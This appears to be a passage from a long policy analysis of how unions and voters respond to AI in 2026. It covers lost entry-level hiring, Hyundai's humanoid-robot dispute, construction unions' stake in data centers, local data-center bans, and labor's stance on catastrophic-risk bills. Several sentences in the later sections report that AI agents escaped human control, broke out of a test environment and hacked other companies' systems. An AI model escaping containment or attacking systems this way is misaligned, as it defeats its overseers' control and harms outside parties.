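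Protection for creative work therefore accounted for about 8 percent of all the responses politicians mentioned, more than three times the share for all kinds of compensation combined. Writers and musicians seem to get far more attention than their numbers would suggest, as they did in Tennessee. They have help from publishers and record companies, which also want stronger copyright. The grouping by topic was exploratory, so the exact shares are less reliable than the totals in the table.

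Radical-left parties were the most likely to call for restricting AI. Greens were evenly split, while social democrats leaned towards promoting it, even though many have historic ties to unions. Radical-right parties promoted AI about as much as mainstream conservatives did, which is a little surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

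Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology. Newsom's vetoes of bills that his own party had passed are consistent with that, although he is a governor, not a member of a parliament.

Speeches are an imperfect guide to laws, particularly in the United States. The study covers national politics, mainly lower houses, so it omits the state legislatures that passed the ELVIS Act and California's labor bills. Unions have won most of their American AI laws in the states, which is why federal preemption matters so much to them.

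## Who loses from AI, who can organize, and why unions disagree

National legislators have proposed very little compensation for workers who lose their jobs to AI, possibly because few large groups have clearly lost them yet. The theater musicians of 1930 knew why they had lost their work. But the clearest losers from AI so far seem to be young people whom employers did not hire, and most of them cannot know that AI was the reason.

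### The missing entry-level jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best American evidence. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could help to automate.

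The study found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

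This gap came from differences in hiring, not from dismissals. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and that drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves.

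It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but exposed occupations also tend to employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education, the difference shrank to about 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, however, because language models are good at much of what people learn at college. Some of the gap also predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample does.

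But the gap remains even after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody knows yet how much.

In late 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample had jobs in the two most exposed groups. By June 2026 that had fallen to about 51. Had it kept pace, it would have been about 63, so the shortfall was roughly 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. That is a serious loss for them, but they make up less than a tenth of the sample, so it barely affects the overall figures.

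### Office workers have few unions

The occupations that language models threaten most are among the least unionized. The 2025 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026).

| Occupational group | Employees | Union members | Share in a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12.2 million | 308,000 | 2.5% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.5 million | 239,000 | 3.7% |
| Business and financial operations | 9.1 million | 427,000 | 4.7% |
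| Office and administrative support | 15.8 million | 1,376,000 | 8.7% |
| Transportation and material moving | 11.1 million | 1,420,000 | 12.8% |
| Construction and extraction | 6.9 million | 1,124,000 | 16.4% |
| Education, training and library | 9.4 million | 3,039,000 | 32.5% |

The first four groups contain most of the office work that language models can do, including software development and customer service. Together they have about 44 million employees, of whom 5.4 percent belong to a union. The 8.7 percent figure for office support overstates membership among most of its workers, because the group includes postal workers, who are heavily unionized. In the finance industry, only 0.8 percent of employees are union members.

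Union members in construction typically earn $1,561 a week, compared with $1,004 for non-members. In computer and mathematical jobs, members earn $1,665 and non-members $2,045. These comparisons don't adjust for employer, region or experience, so they don't show that joining a union would cut a programmer's pay. But a programmer looking around will see much less evidence that unions raise wages than an electrician will.

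Unions can be powerful even in an industry where few workers belong to one. In the same survey, union membership in film and sound recording was only 11 percent, but the writers and actors still shut down Hollywood because their unions covered nearly everyone the studios needed for scripted work. Some office workers may also be at a chokepoint, which would give them structural power, but they aren't organized to use it. A few engineers who keep a bank's payment system running could probably do as much damage in a day as a crew of dockworkers.

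Unions want the law to make organizing easier. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, produced with the AFL-CIO's technology arm and other groups, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to win protections. It recommends the PRO Act, a long-standing bill to strengthen the right to organize. The bill could help people who have jobs in exposed occupations, but a union usually begins with a vote among a company's employees, which excludes people the company never hired.

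### The worker who is never hired

Suppose a company used to hire 10 trainees a year from 200 applicants, and now that it has AI it hires 5. It rejects 195 people instead of 190, and none of them can tell whether they would have been among the five extra hires, so each of the 200 applicants has seen their chance of a job fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The missing jobs would have meant a great deal to the five people who got them, but the loss is spread over 200 people who have never met.

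This worsens the collective action problem that Mancur Olson described. The workers he wrote about at least shared a trade and knew what they stood to lose. The rejected applicants have no workplace to meet in and cannot strike, and they soon scatter into other jobs or more education.

Current employees are better placed to object, but they have less reason to, because they kept their jobs and AI may make those jobs easier. Unions have often put existing members ahead of newcomers, as the printers did with the Linotype. A slow fall in hiring can therefore shrink an occupation without provoking the dispute that layoffs would.

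AI also affects workers in the same job differently. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent. Less experienced agents improved most, while the best agents gained a little speed and in some cases did slightly worse work. An employer with a fixed number of calls to answer can use the gain to hire fewer beginners, although their improvement could also make them more attractive to hire.

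Freelancers have clearer losses and are even harder to organize. Another study that Marciniak reviews found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to text and image generators got less work and earned less after those tools came out, even if they had strong records. Most freelancers have many clients and no single employer, and American labor law does not give the self-employed a right to bargain collectively.

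Young people who cannot find work can still vote, and so can their parents. If AI displaces many experienced office workers, the losers will be much easier to identify, and many will have colleagues, savings and professional associations. The lack of organized resistance among office workers in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after mass layoffs.

### Do threatened workers want restriction or money?

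Research from before ChatGPT suggests that many workers would rather slow technology down than accept money for a lost job, contrary to what the bargaining model assumes. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed workers in Spain and found that most thought new technology was good for their workplace. A worried minority, more common in jobs that are easier to automate, disagreed. They were hardly more likely than others to want compensation, either in the survey answers or in an experiment, but preferred policies to slow technological change.

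Telling people that automation threatens jobs may not change their politics much. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three experiments in which American workers read about automation's effects on jobs. The workers became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

These results fit the parliamentary speeches, in which politicians proposed regulating AI far more often than compensating workers. They are harder to reconcile with the contracts unions sign. One explanation is that survey respondents give up nothing by answering, while a union has to decide whether to give up a pay rise to keep a machine out. A union at one of the world's largest carmakers faced that choice in 2026.

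### Hyundai's union and the humanoid robot

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group showed the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. It planned to put the robots to work from 2028, and its share price rose to record highs. The carmaker's South Korean union responded with an internal letter in which it warned of "employment shocks" and said that "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without an agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). The Korea Times (2026) quoted the union as saying the robots were "aimed at cutting labor costs".

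This union was much stronger than any that American office workers have. It had about 40,000 members at a single company, and more than 86 percent of them voted in June to authorize a strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). The union demanded guarantees of employment and working conditions in relation to AI, as well as a bonus worth 30 percent of the previous year's net profit.

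Members stopped work for 60 hours in all, including the first full-day strike in ten years. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates that the strikes reduced production by about 55,200 vehicles and sales by more than 2.3 trillion won, or roughly $1.7 billion.

The deal of 25 August gave the workers higher base pay, a large bonus and company shares. It would also raise the retirement age from 60 if the law changed. The workers won much less on robots. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses and to share information about new projects. Hollywood's writers had rejected a similar offer of meetings about technology in 2023. The published terms do not include a veto over robots, and Hyundai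 said both sides recognized that robotics and AI were essential to the industry's future.

The company also agreed to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026), an article for the Korean news site Newsway, describes the deal as close to a trade between the pace of automation and job security. The hiring clause is unusual because it helps people who do not yet work at Hyundai and whom automation might otherwise keep from being hired. It also suits the union, which needs new members as older ones retire. But the 500 hires equal little more than 1 percent of the union's membership, and Hyundai Motor Group plans to deploy 25,000 Atlas robots.

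Many members were unhappy with the deal, which passed with 61.55 percent of the votes cast, or 48.4 percent of all members, according to 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*. Members had disagreed with the company about much besides robots, including bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, so the vote is weak evidence of how they felt about the robot clause.

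The union may have settled because the bonus was available immediately and the robots were still two years away. It will negotiate again in 2027, before the first deployment. *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyundai and the union have also been considering a fixed monthly wage. Production workers now earn part of their pay from overtime and night shifts, which robots could take over. A fixed wage would protect their income but would not stop Hyundai from using robots.

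Hyundai will use Atlas robots first at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no members. London's dockers had the same weakness when ships could go to Felixstowe instead. If the robots work well in Georgia, the company can shift production there or use their performance to press for robots in Korea. The union can shut down the Korean factories as long as Hyundai needs its members, but it cannot stop the company from learning in Georgia how to run a factory with fewer workers.

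### Why electricians want data centers

American unions have a different problem, because some of their members earn a living by building AI's infrastructure. AI companies need more data centers, which are warehouses full of computers, to train new models and run existing ones. Building each one takes large numbers of electricians, plumbers, pipefitters and carpenters.

This work arrived when much other construction was declining. In *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. It totaled more than $133 billion over two years.

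Construction workers can earn high hourly pay but often go without work between projects, so a long run of large projects is worth a great deal to them. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which covers Northern Virginia, has been able to offer members many more hours and take on hundreds of new apprentices. Apprenticeships are also a selective incentive, because a young electrician who wants one has a good reason to join, which strengthens the union.

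The construction unions have formal agreements with AI companies. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. In April it announced a labor agreement to build a campus in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate project. Bomey reports that the electricians' and plumbers' unions have also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight moratoriums on data centers.

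Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, made the unions' case for data centers in The New York Times in August, arguing that people who want to keep using Instagram, streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support the buildings that make these things possible. This is a fair point about data centers in general, since many do ordinary computing, but it is a weaker defense of the current boom, much of which exists to serve AI.

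Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in The Guardian in September that labor must unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible. Members of the electricians' union can earn wages building data centers, while the office workers in OPEIU bear much of the risk from the AI that runs in them.

Both positions are reasonable for the members each union represents. An electricians' local that refused data center work would probably lose it to a non-union contractor, and the data center might be built anyway. Turner's argument is about all the construction unions refusing together, which would seriously delay projects because experienced electricians are hard to replace. This is again a collective action problem, but this time the people making the sacrifice would not be the ones who benefit most.

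The building trades are therefore at one of the best chokepoints in the AI industry, but they have strong reasons not to use it. Dockworkers used theirs because the ships that depended on them also carried the containers that threatened their jobs. AI does not yet threaten to replace electricians, so they have no comparable reason to stop work.

### The moratorium bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction of data centers until the federal government establishes safeguards. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants among its supporters.

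Nurses, professors and flight attendants get little work from building data centers, so they would lose almost nothing by supporting the bill. The bill would go further than most of what unions have asked for, because a long national pause on data centers would make it harder to build more capable AI systems in the first place.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled moratorium legislation, but said over the summer that the union did not support a national moratorium. The AFT partners with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI.

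The AFT may have reasons for staying neutral other than the AI companies' support. Teachers are well organized and have less to fear from AI than office workers do, and in California they have already won laws against replacing them with AI. A union that expects its members to use AI at work also has good reason to want a say in how they learn to use it. And the AFT belongs to the AFL-CIO along with the building trades, and may not want to fight them over a bill with little chance of passing. Still, the AFT relies on AI companies for a training program, and could lose their support if it campaigned against them.

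The Teamsters are on the restrictive side of the split, and their leaders want a human operator in autonomous vehicles. Their main demand is about deployment. A driver's job is safe if the law requires a driver, however many data centers there are. Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, has also criticized the idea that technology should be used to cut jobs and raise profits. Arthur Wheaton, a labor expert at Cornell, says of the disagreement between unions, "One loses, the other might gain." According to Bomey, he thinks many unions will support technology that comes with training and does not replace anyone.

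### Voters reject data centers

Voters have been much more united than unions. About seven in ten Americans told Gallup they oppose building an AI data center in their area. In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of people polled in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

On 3 November, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures about data centers, and voters sided against data centers on all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance and two other communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, far less than a large AI campus needs. Granville, Piqua and three others banned data centers outright. Voters also opposed the industry on all seven measures in Illinois, though some were advisory.

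The 40-to-1 result exaggerates how hostile the country is to data centers, because these measures reached the ballot in places where opponents were already organized. But polls also show opposition, and data centers were an issue in larger races too. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the incumbent "the face of data centers". In Texas, the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a state sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Both Texas candidates could have won for other reasons, since Democrats did well across the state (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

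Most of this opposition has little to do with displaced workers. Voters told reporters they worried about water, electricity, noise and land. Ruddock quotes an organizer in El Paso who said rural Texans had noticed politicians closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. The people making these complaints live near a site, which gives them an advantage over the rejected job applicant. They know exactly which building they object to, can meet in the town hall, and vote in the same local election.

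Residents also have less reason than unions to drop their opposition to a data center for compensation. No one can pay a whole town as easily as an employer can pay a union, and residents who care about their water supply may not want the money. Some towns do accept a data center in return for lower taxes or a new school.

A local ban may move a data center without preventing it, because a company that cannot build in Piqua can look for land elsewhere in Ohio or in another state. If enough places refuse, construction will slow down and become more expensive. That could restrain AI development somewhat, even though almost nobody voted with that in mind. But the opposition could end once developers offer to pay for their own power plants and use less water, because the opponents would have got what they wanted.

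### Pensions and AI shares

Workers also have money in the companies that threaten their jobs. Mills Rodrigo argues that much of union members' financial future depends on AI's success, whatever their position on it, because AI companies' high valuations are holding up the stock market and more working-class Americans than ever own shares.

Losses in retirement funds should matter most to workers who have large savings and jobs that AI is unlikely to take. Suppose workers hold 30 percent of their retirement funds in shares that depend on AI, and these shares fall by 40 percent after a strict new law. A 30-year-old office worker with $100,000 saved would lose $12,000, but the law could still be a good bargain if that worker might otherwise lose a $60,000 job. A 63-year-old electrician with $500,000 saved would lose $60,000, and AI was unlikely to take that job before retirement.

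The risk to pensions is a weak reason for most younger workers to oppose restrictions, but a stronger one for older workers, who are more likely to belong to a union. In 2025, 12.6 percent of employees aged 45 to 54 were union members, compared with 4.7 percent of those under 25. So the young workers who seem to be losing most from AI have far fewer votes inside unions than the older workers with the most savings in AI shares.

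If AI shares are overvalued, they may fall even without a new law, so a pension fund that depends on them has more reason to diversify than to protect the industry.

### What the split costs labor

The AFL-CIO's leaders have been reluctant to side with the majority of Americans who oppose local data centers. Mills Rodrigo thinks labor cannot use that opposition unless its unions agree or the movement is willing to defy some of its most powerful members. That seems right about data centers, since construction unions have been prominent in fighting moratorium bills in the states and in Congress, and a legislator who wants to vote against one can now cite union support.

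The building trades can have this effect even though construction and extraction workers make up only about 8 percent of American union members. Each of these workers can see what they would lose from a moratorium, while most office workers face a loss that may never happen. As Olson would have expected, the smaller group with the larger and more certain stake is better organized.

The damage is smaller on workplace rules. An electrician loses nothing when California requires a manager to review a dismissal or keeps a teacher in the classroom, so the construction unions have little reason to oppose such laws. The AFL-CIO could campaign for them in 2026 even though its member unions disagreed about data centers.

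Supporters of a moratorium could try to win over the construction unions by offering them other work. Power lines, housing and public buildings need many of the same trades, so a government could in principle pair a pause with spending on those. Data center construction is worth about $78 billion a year at July's rate. Much of that pays for materials, so the government could spend less, but it would still have to find tens of billions of dollars a year and convince the unions that the work would last. AI companies are already paying for data centers and have contracts available now.

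## Unions and the campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, 2024 to 2026

Few of the people fighting over data centers talk mainly about catastrophic risk, though the outcome of those fights could affect how quickly companies build more capable AI. But since 2024 several American unions have taken positions on catastrophic risk itself, backing a safety bill in California and signing a declaration against superintelligence. This required very little sacrifice from their members, so it is weak evidence of what they would give up to slow AI development.

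### SB 1047 and SB 53

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*, developers would have had to keep a way to shut a model down and share their safety plans with the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Some of these duties would have applied before training began, so the bill was a mild form of restraint on development.

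Three advocacy groups, rather than unions, sponsored California's AI safety bill, SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their statement *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) lists the unions of service workers, food workers and iron workers among the bill's supporters, along with SAG-AFTRA and the California Federation of Labor Unions.

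SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, joined more than 100 entertainment figures in a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. They thanked him for signing the union's bills on digital replicas a week earlier and said SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". A way to shut down a dangerous model would do nothing for an actor's pay, so the union's leaders seem to have cared about the wider risk.

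Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed it. In his veto message, he argued for regulating deployment instead of development, objecting that the bill singled out models by cost and size whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Actors thus lost the bill meant to protect everybody less than a month after Newsom signed the replica laws that protected their own work. I know of no evidence that he traded one for the other, but signing those laws probably made it easier for him to disappoint the union over SB 1047.

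The Iron Workers supported SB 1047, although their union belongs to the construction coalition that now works with OpenAI. The bill would not have stopped anyone from building a data center, so ironworkers could back it without risking any work.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, to report serious safety incidents to the state, and to send the state summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of AI, which almost no workplace law covers. None of the law's three sponsors was a union either, but it includes a labor protection that forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

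### What the unions signed in 2026

In March 2026 three labor bodies endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which goes much further than either California bill. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The declaration also rejects AI designed to improve itself autonomously and calls for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control.

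*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists SAG-AFTRA, the AFT and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute as the labor endorsers. They signed alongside evangelical leaders, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The endorsement commits the unions to very little. Signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the Declaration's 33 principles, and the Tech Institute is one arm of a federation of 65 unions. The following month, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, called AI the biggest threat to working people "of our lifetime", but the dangers she named were to workers' safety, privacy and jobs (Broadband Breakfast, *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*, 2026).

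The announcement mentions no union money and no promise to withhold votes from politicians who disagree. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, was running its own advertising campaign, costing up to $8 million. Its polling found that 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. That statement is easy to agree with, and the result does not show how many would accept a ban that made AI products worse or more expensive.

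The Declaration says little about jobs outside its preamble. It calls for society to share AI's benefits and decide democratically how AI changes work, but not for bargaining rights or limits on layoffs. Protecting their members' contracts was therefore not the unions' main reason for signing it.

The AFT's own resolution is a better guide to its priorities. The union, which has 1.8 million members, wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies in 2025, but by May 2026 it was campaigning for limits on AI in schools, according to Sparks (2026). In the resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in July, the union demands a right to bargain over AI and to refuse unsafe systems, a tax on technology companies, environmental limits on data centers, and no AI use by elementary school pupils. The resolution contains nothing on superintelligence or a pause in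 development.

### The Assembly and the ban bill

Catastrophic risk became a much bigger political issue that September. According to Senator Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies' systems. On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

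Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute hosted in Washington on 15 September. Several hundred people attended. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders warned AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and wanted the president to act alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

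Sanders was using the fear of displacement to argue for restraining AI development, which is what supporters of a labor alliance hope for. But labor does not seem to have been prominent at the event. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) listed among the expected attendees Hollywood actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, but named no union leader.

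The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying such systems, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

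This definition is much broader than the usual definition of superintelligence as AI far beyond human ability. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president thought might already count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. A ban on AI that matches people could therefore cover systems that companies already sell or will sell soon, which gives those companies a strong reason to oppose it.

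The supporters named in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) were AI company employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

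| Measure | Labor bodies named as supporters | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | SAG-AFTRA, service workers, food workers, Iron Workers, California Federation of Labor Unions | Supported a specific bill |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | SAG-AFTRA, AFT, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Agreed with the spirit of 33 principles |
| Data center moratorium (March 2026) | Nurses, university professors, flight attendants | Supported a specific bill |
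| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | None in the sponsors' announcement or Cappelletti's report | No union support reported |

A union may have endorsed the ban bill with less publicity, but labor was clearly not leading the campaign for it. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF 2026).

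### Are the extinction warnings hype?

That month the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, went further than her union's July resolution. She said warnings that rogue AI agents could dominate or even extinguish humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* reported that she called on policymakers to act.

Other unions wanted people to concentrate on harms AI was already causing. After contacting SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East, The Verge reported that entertainment labor groups were urging the public to "stay focused on what’s already happening" (quoted in Labor Heritage Foundation, *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings*, 2026). SAG-AFTRA had supported both SB 1047 and the Declaration. It can believe in the larger danger and still think it will achieve more by working on digital replicas,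 where it has a contract and can strike.

Some writers on the left think the larger danger is not real. According to Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, they dismiss the warnings as "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna present AI as elaborate autocomplete and talk of extinction as a scam. The British author Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the related point that a warning about extinction also advertises the product's power.

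Serazio's point is plausible, but a warning can help sales and still be true. OpenAI and Meta both fought SB 1047, which is hard to explain if they wanted the public and the government to act on their warnings. A cynic could reply that they wanted the attention without the regulation. But by September 2026, the heads of several leading companies were asking for an industry-wide slowdown. A slowdown might protect the companies already in the lead, but asking for one seems an unlikely sales tactic.

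The claim that AI is only autocomplete has also become much harder to defend. A system does not need humanlike understanding to break out of a test environment and hack another company, as OpenAI's agents did that summer. Phillips adds that independent academics and officials, including the governor of the Bank of England, who is concerned about the banking system, have warned of serious dangers from AI. None of this shows that AI will kill everyone, and Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher, reasonably asked how it would. But AI-designed viruses and attacks on infrastructure are dangerous enough to justify concern even if extinction is unlikely.

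Warnings that AI might take over the world are awkward for unions because they also argue that AI cannot do their members' jobs properly. The AFT's resolution says that no machine can replace the humanity and expertise of educators, and actors say much the same about synthetic performers. AI could be both dangerous and bad at these jobs, since a system can be a poor teacher of six-year-olds and an excellent hacker, but that combination is harder to explain to members.

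### Harm to people outside the bargain

In the earlier bargaining model, a buyout is possible whenever employers gain more from a machine (G) than workers lose (L). The model leaves out harm to anyone else. If the expected value of that harm is H, society as a whole is better off with the machine only if G is greater than L + H. When G is greater than L but less than L + H, the employer and the union can still make a deal, but it does more harm than good.

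In the earlier example, G was $500 million a year and L was $300 million. Suppose the machine also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost outsiders $400 billion. That makes H $400 million a year. The machine's total cost is now $700 million a year, which is $200 million more than the employers gain. But the range of prices that both sides would accept does not change, because neither side pays for H.

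The buyout also removes some of outsiders' protection. If the union fights, it blocks the machine with probability p, so outsiders expect to lose (1 − p)H. If the union sells its consent, they expect to lose the full H, so the deal costs them pH, or $160 million a year at p = 0.4. Outsiders lose more when a stronger union settles, because it would have protected them more by fighting.

Outsiders could try to pay the union to keep fighting. They could afford to outbid the employers, because the employers and workers together gain only p(G − L), or $80 million, from the deal. But outsiders face an extreme form of Olson's collective action problem: if 100 million people share the loss, each expects to lose just $1.60 a year from the deal.

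Extinction is different because each person would lose so much. Phillips reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, or about 1 percent a year if spread evenly. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate might value removing the risk at $130,000 a year. The worker in the example stood to lose only $30,000 a year from displacement.

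A worker who believes the warnings has a strong selfish reason to want AI development to stop, but that worker's union may have almost no influence over the risk. Most workplace agreements, such as a studio's promise not to use AI scripts, barely change the chance of a catastrophe, because most of the danger comes from companies that train more capable systems. Decisions about development could change that chance enormously.

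### Which labor demands reach the AI companies

Restricting deployment can reduce catastrophic risk if it keeps unreliable AI out of places such as power stations. Most of the restrictions unions have won serve other purposes, and they leave AI companies free to train new models and use them internally.

| Demand | Effect on training new models | Effect on AI companies' internal use |
|---|---|---|
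| Consent and pay for digital replicas | Little, though some contracts require consent to train on a performer's data | None |
| Human operators in trucks and cranes | None directly | None |
| Human review of dismissals | None | Protects the companies' own staff but does not limit AI research |
| Levies on AI companies | Leave less money for training, unless investors replace it | Little, unless the levy is on computing |
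| Data center moratorium | Limits new computing power, but not existing or foreign data centers | Same limits |
| Superintelligence ban and pause | Stops the covered systems | Applies even if a company never sells them |

Internal use matters because a company can use its best model for AI research before releasing it to customers. If that speeds up the research, the company can build a more dangerous system without selling anything to a studio, port or school. The OpenAI agents that hacked another company were in a test environment, so a rule on how employers use AI would not have applied to them.

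The moratorium is the only measure in the table that has significant union support and would clearly limit development. Its effect would be gradual, since companies could keep using their existing data centers and improve their training methods. They could also build abroad. Still, a long national moratorium would make very large training projects harder.

### Four-year contracts and faster AI

Union contracts also change slowly compared with AI. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Hollywood's new contracts last 48 months. If the trend held for that long, the length would double about 13 times, making the tasks roughly 10,000 times longer.

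METR's highest figure for public models was 27 hours. Multiplying that by 10,000 gives about 135 years of full-time work. The trend could slow, and nobody knows how to test AI on tasks that long, so this is not a forecast. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, the length of tasks AI can do would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours during the contract, more than a year's work for one person.

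Earlier unions had more time to react than unions facing AI do. The Linotype took about 15 years to spread after the printers claimed it. The West Coast dockworkers gave up their work rules in 1960, several years before containers became common. The video game performers negotiated for almost three years before they had a contract with AI rules. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about ten times in that period.

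Unions could ask for clauses that reopen the contract before it expires if AI passes an agreed test. The actors' contract already has a similar rule, which requires producers to bargain with the union before using a synthetic performer. Such a clause would still only let the union renegotiate with studios over how they use a new system, not with the company that trained it.

### Who could stop development

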